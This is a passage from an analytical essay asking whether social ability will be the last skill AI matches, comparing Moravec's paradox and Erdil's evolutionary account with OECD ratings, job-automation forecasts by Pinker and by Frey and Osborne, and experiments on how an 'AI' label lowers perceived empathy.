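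This second factor explains more about social ability than age does. Developers have had billions of photographs and an enormous amount of text to train on, which would explain why machines learned to recognise faces and hold written conversations. They have had much less material that shows people together in a room and records what each was thinking. The important division may therefore be between what people have written down or photographed and what they haven't, and both the ancient and the recent parts of social life include some of each.

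Erdil's account is hard to test. He published it in December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it explains only after the fact why fluent chatbots came before household robots. He also admits that extra time helps evolution only if a better design exists. He believes one does partly because machines still perform poorly at some skills that evolved long ago, so it is partly circular to explain that poor performance by how well evolution has optimised those skills.

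### The order so far

Erdil expected progress over the next few years in the abstract parts of mathematics and research, in software engineering, and in writing, music and digital art. He expected plumbing, car repair and surgery to take longer. His forecast has mostly held so far for mathematics and software. According to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, several leading models meet or exceed human baselines in competition mathematics, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a year. The coding score probably overstates the models' ability. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the test as flawed, and an audit by OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

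The table compares the two predicted orders with what has happened.

| Ability | Moravec's landscape | Erdil's expectation | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowlands | Early | Machines passed people by the 1950s |
| Chess | Foothills | Early | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Mathematics and coding | Foothills, for theorem proving | Early | Models match or beat people on many tests |
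| Written conversation | Part of a peak | Early, since language is recent | Models pass short Turing tests |
| Reading people in person | Part of a peak | Late, if it counts as perception | Vision networks trail people at judging who is interacting |
| Walking and handling objects | Peaks | Late | Robots still do best in controlled settings |

The broad order fits Moravec's landscape, since arithmetic fell first, chess followed, and robots still can't do everything that hands can. But the social peak has not gone under all at once. Written conversation was among the first things that language models did well, and it came before reliable reasoning. Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, describe a scene for the sitcom *Seinfeld* that an early ChatGPT wrote, complete with a passable joke. They also report that the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised AI from the 39th to the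 96th percentile of human performance on college physics problems. The model behind the first ChatGPT could thus write banter for four friends in a café but was worse than most students at physics. (Its comic timing was not perfect. At one point, the audience laughs because Elaine orders a chicken salad.)

The most systematic attempt to compare abilities comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In June 2025, it published ratings of the best AI systems of November 2024 in nine areas, on scales from 1, for problems that researchers solved long ago, to 5, for everything people can do. Language, vision, creativity, and knowledge and memory received a 3. Social interaction received a 2, as did problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation and robotic intelligence.

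Five of the nine areas share the lowest score, so these ratings don't show that social ability is further behind than the rest. A 2 on one scale is also not the same distance from human ability as a 2 on another. The OECD explains that scores cluster at 2 and 3 as an indirect result of how it built the scales, with past achievements at the bottom and remaining problems at the top. The ratings also predate most reasoning models, which, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, won't be rated until the next edition. AI problem solving in particular has changed a great deal since the ratings were made.

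On the social scale, a system at level 3 can take turns at a road junction or handle simple group dynamics. One at level 4 can catch a waiter's eye or judge when to interrupt a group, and one at level 5 can pick up new social norms. The OECD gives level 2 to both GPT-4o, a language model, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, but this single number leaves out most of what one would want to know about either. GPT-4o remembers well what people tell it but has no body and no stable identity. AIBO has a body but can solve only much simpler social problems.

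Some of the accompanying text is also hard to reconcile with the evidence. The OECD credits GPT-4o with strong social memory, then lists limited social memory among AI's remaining problems. It states that AI lacks theory of mind, although GPT-4 had matched people on false-belief tasks in a study that year. Driverless taxis were already handling ordinary junctions in several American cities in 2024. This doesn't put them at level 3, because a system must have most of the abilities at a level to be rated there, but it suggests that machines don't gain abilities one level at a time.

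### What happened to the safe jobs

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker applied Moravec's paradox to jobs. He predicted that intelligent machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades. A receptionist recognises faces, answers questions and walks across the room, all of which a four-year-old can do but the computers of 1994 could not.

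Receptionists still exist three decades later, so the forecast has held up reasonably well as a prediction that the job would survive. It is a less reliable guide to whether machines can match a receptionist's social ability. Many people who would once have spoken to a receptionist now book appointments on a website, which can't recognise anyone's face or notice that a caller is upset. Most requests are predictable enough for a simple program to handle, and it can pass the rest to a person.

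Frey and Osborne make the same point about manual work. Engineers automated lamplighting by changing the lamps, not by building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. A job can therefore disappear before any machine matches the skill of the people who did it, so counting jobs is a poor way to find out which skills machines have.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were exposed to automation. They expected creativity, social intelligence and unstructured manual work to remain safe without a major leap in technology, and rated scientists and software engineers as low-risk. They included social intelligence because chatbots performed badly at the time. Even the most successful one, Eugene Goostman, persuaded a third of its judges that it was human only by posing as a boy from Odessa with weak English. However, they noted that a computer could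 in principle make a subtle joke if it had a large enough collection of human jokes and a way to grade the results.

A decade later, they accepted that chatbots could do many things that had once required human social intelligence, and narrowed the claim. They expected machines to take over brief, impersonal dealings, such as telemarketing. Unless AI made a major advance, they thought, people would keep the dealings that take place in person or depend on a long relationship. Amazon, for example, has human account managers for large brands such as Nestlé but uses AI for contracts too small to be worth a person's time. They also cited research in which some doctors were much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicine, and thought that trust built in person helped.

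The narrower claim is more plausible, but part of the argument for it now looks wrong. Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already close to their limit, and doubted that developers would use much more computation for training. Training Grok 4 took about 25 times as much computation as training GPT-4. That mistake partly underlies their doubts about whether companies would trust an unreliable model with important customers, but it doesn't affect the value of meeting in person.

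Between 2017 and 2023, the consultancy McKinsey also moved its estimate of when AI would match the top quarter of people at social and emotional reasoning 20 to 25 years earlier, according to Deseret News. The revision doesn't show that AI has reached that level, but a forecast that changed so much in six years was weak evidence that social skill would come late.

The OECD (2026) has since used its ratings to compare AI with the requirements of occupations. It finds AI furthest from work that needs judgement, responsibility and an understanding of other people. The low social rating went into that calculation, so the result isn't independent evidence that social ability lags. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Receptionists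 and cooks, two of Pinker's three secure jobs, are therefore in the most exposed groups. A small total gap can still mislead, because a machine that can't handle food can't do a cook's job, even if it can do everything else in a kitchen. The OECD warns that the measure doesn't predict job losses.

A forecast for teaching depends heavily on whether social skill counts as difficult. Erdil says teachers work in person but don't need complex perception or dexterity, so his version of the paradox gives their jobs little protection. The OECD tentatively judges that teachers need level 5 in social interaction, because they have to notice who has lost interest, respond to emotions and keep a class of very different children motivated. If the OECD is right, Erdil has left out much of the perception that teaching requires, such as reading faces and posture to see that a child has stopped following.

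### Scoring as well as people

If "matched" means equalling people's test scores, social ability is not last. Models have beaten average human scores on tests of emotional understanding and social judgement, while robots still can't do much of what a cook or a plumber does. To defend Moravec's order, one has to argue that those tests are too easy.

This view has some merit, because written tests leave out much of the work of noticing social cues, and machines are worse at that work. Researchers have few tests that require a machine to join a group, work out who is annoyed with whom and speak at the right moment. With more such tests, social ability might look about as far behind as physical manipulation.

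But written tests of other abilities are also tidier than the real work. A competition problem is much tidier than the work of a mathematician who has to decide what is worth proving. If written tests are enough to show that machines have matched humans at mathematics, they should be enough for social reasoning too. If they aren't, the order in which machines match human abilities becomes less certain.

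### Getting on with people for years

"Matched" can also mean that a machine deals with real people over months or years as well as a person does. The case that social ability will be matched last is much stronger in this sense. Dealing with people draws on perception, language, memory, timing and judgement, and a machine can't do it as well as people until it equals them in the component abilities that matter. Learning is also slow, because a careless remark may damage a friendship in a way that shows only months later, and developers can't quickly repeat the friendship many times to find out which remark caused the damage.

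The OECD goes further by defining full human social interaction as taking place between distinct, embodied individuals over time. Its social scale therefore includes elements of language, problem solving and physical embodiment that also appear on its other scales. Under this definition, machines would almost certainly be late to match human social interaction, however evolution shaped the brain.

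The definition seems too strict. Someone who is paralysed and communicates by typing can be a perceptive and loyal friend, and many people keep up friendships mostly by message. A machine might learn to do this without being able to handle objects. If users allowed it, the machine could also learn from millions of conversations at once, and so observe more quarrels and reconciliations than anyone could in a lifetime. A repair robot has to collect much of its experience by working on physical equipment, one repair at a time. Machines may therefore match people at long relationships conducted in writing before they match them at skilled manual work, while dealing with people in a room may take as long as manual work or longer. Most experiments last minutes, so there is too little evidence to say more.

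Longer experiments would also need a measure that doesn't rely only on how people feel about the machine. The OECD notes that people tend to believe AI systems are responding to them socially even when they aren't. ELIZA, a program from 1966, could seem sympathetic to a user without understanding anything. It turned whatever users typed into a question, so someone who mentioned a friend's betrayal might get back "Why do you feel betrayed?"

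### Being accepted

People can also refuse a machine a role it performs well. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations from their lives and received AI-written replies. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a person had written them. Those who were told that a person had replied but suspected that the person had used AI also gave lower ratings.

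AI wrote the words in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to a lack of skill. Yin and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar effect in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

Readers may have good reason, rather than a prejudice, for valuing a reply less when it is labelled as a machine's. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. A reader can check from the text whether the writer has understood her situation, but not whether the writer cares. A person who writes "I was so sorry to hear this" has also given her some time and attention. If she thinks a machine has no feelings and gives up nothing by replying,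 it makes sense for her to value the same sentence less when a machine writes it.

Moravec wrote that the presence of minds in machines would be "self-evident" once machines matched people at even the abilities hardest to automate. His example was Kasparov, who thought he saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's moves and worried that people were secretly helping it, while the team that built it did not claim it was intelligent. Moravec predicted that the engineers who best understood a robot's workings would be the last to admit that it had a mind. The labelling experiments suggest that ordinary users may also be reluctant, since they received the same reply differently when it was labelled "AI".

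Machines may never match people in roles that depend on the other party being human. However good its replies become, a machine cannot be someone who has also lost a parent. Institutions can also have their own reasons for keeping a person in a role. Erdil expects AI to do much of the work of senior managers while people keep the posts for social and legal reasons. The OECD suggests asking whether society ever wants AI to carry out a given task before asking whether it can.

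Acceptance varies widely between roles, though, and can change. The participants in the labelling experiments mostly dealt with a stranger's reply to something painful, which is where a human sender should matter most. A caller who wants to move a dental appointment may not care who answers, and someone with an embarrassing question may prefer a machine. The persuasion experiments don't show how common such preferences are, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a machine.
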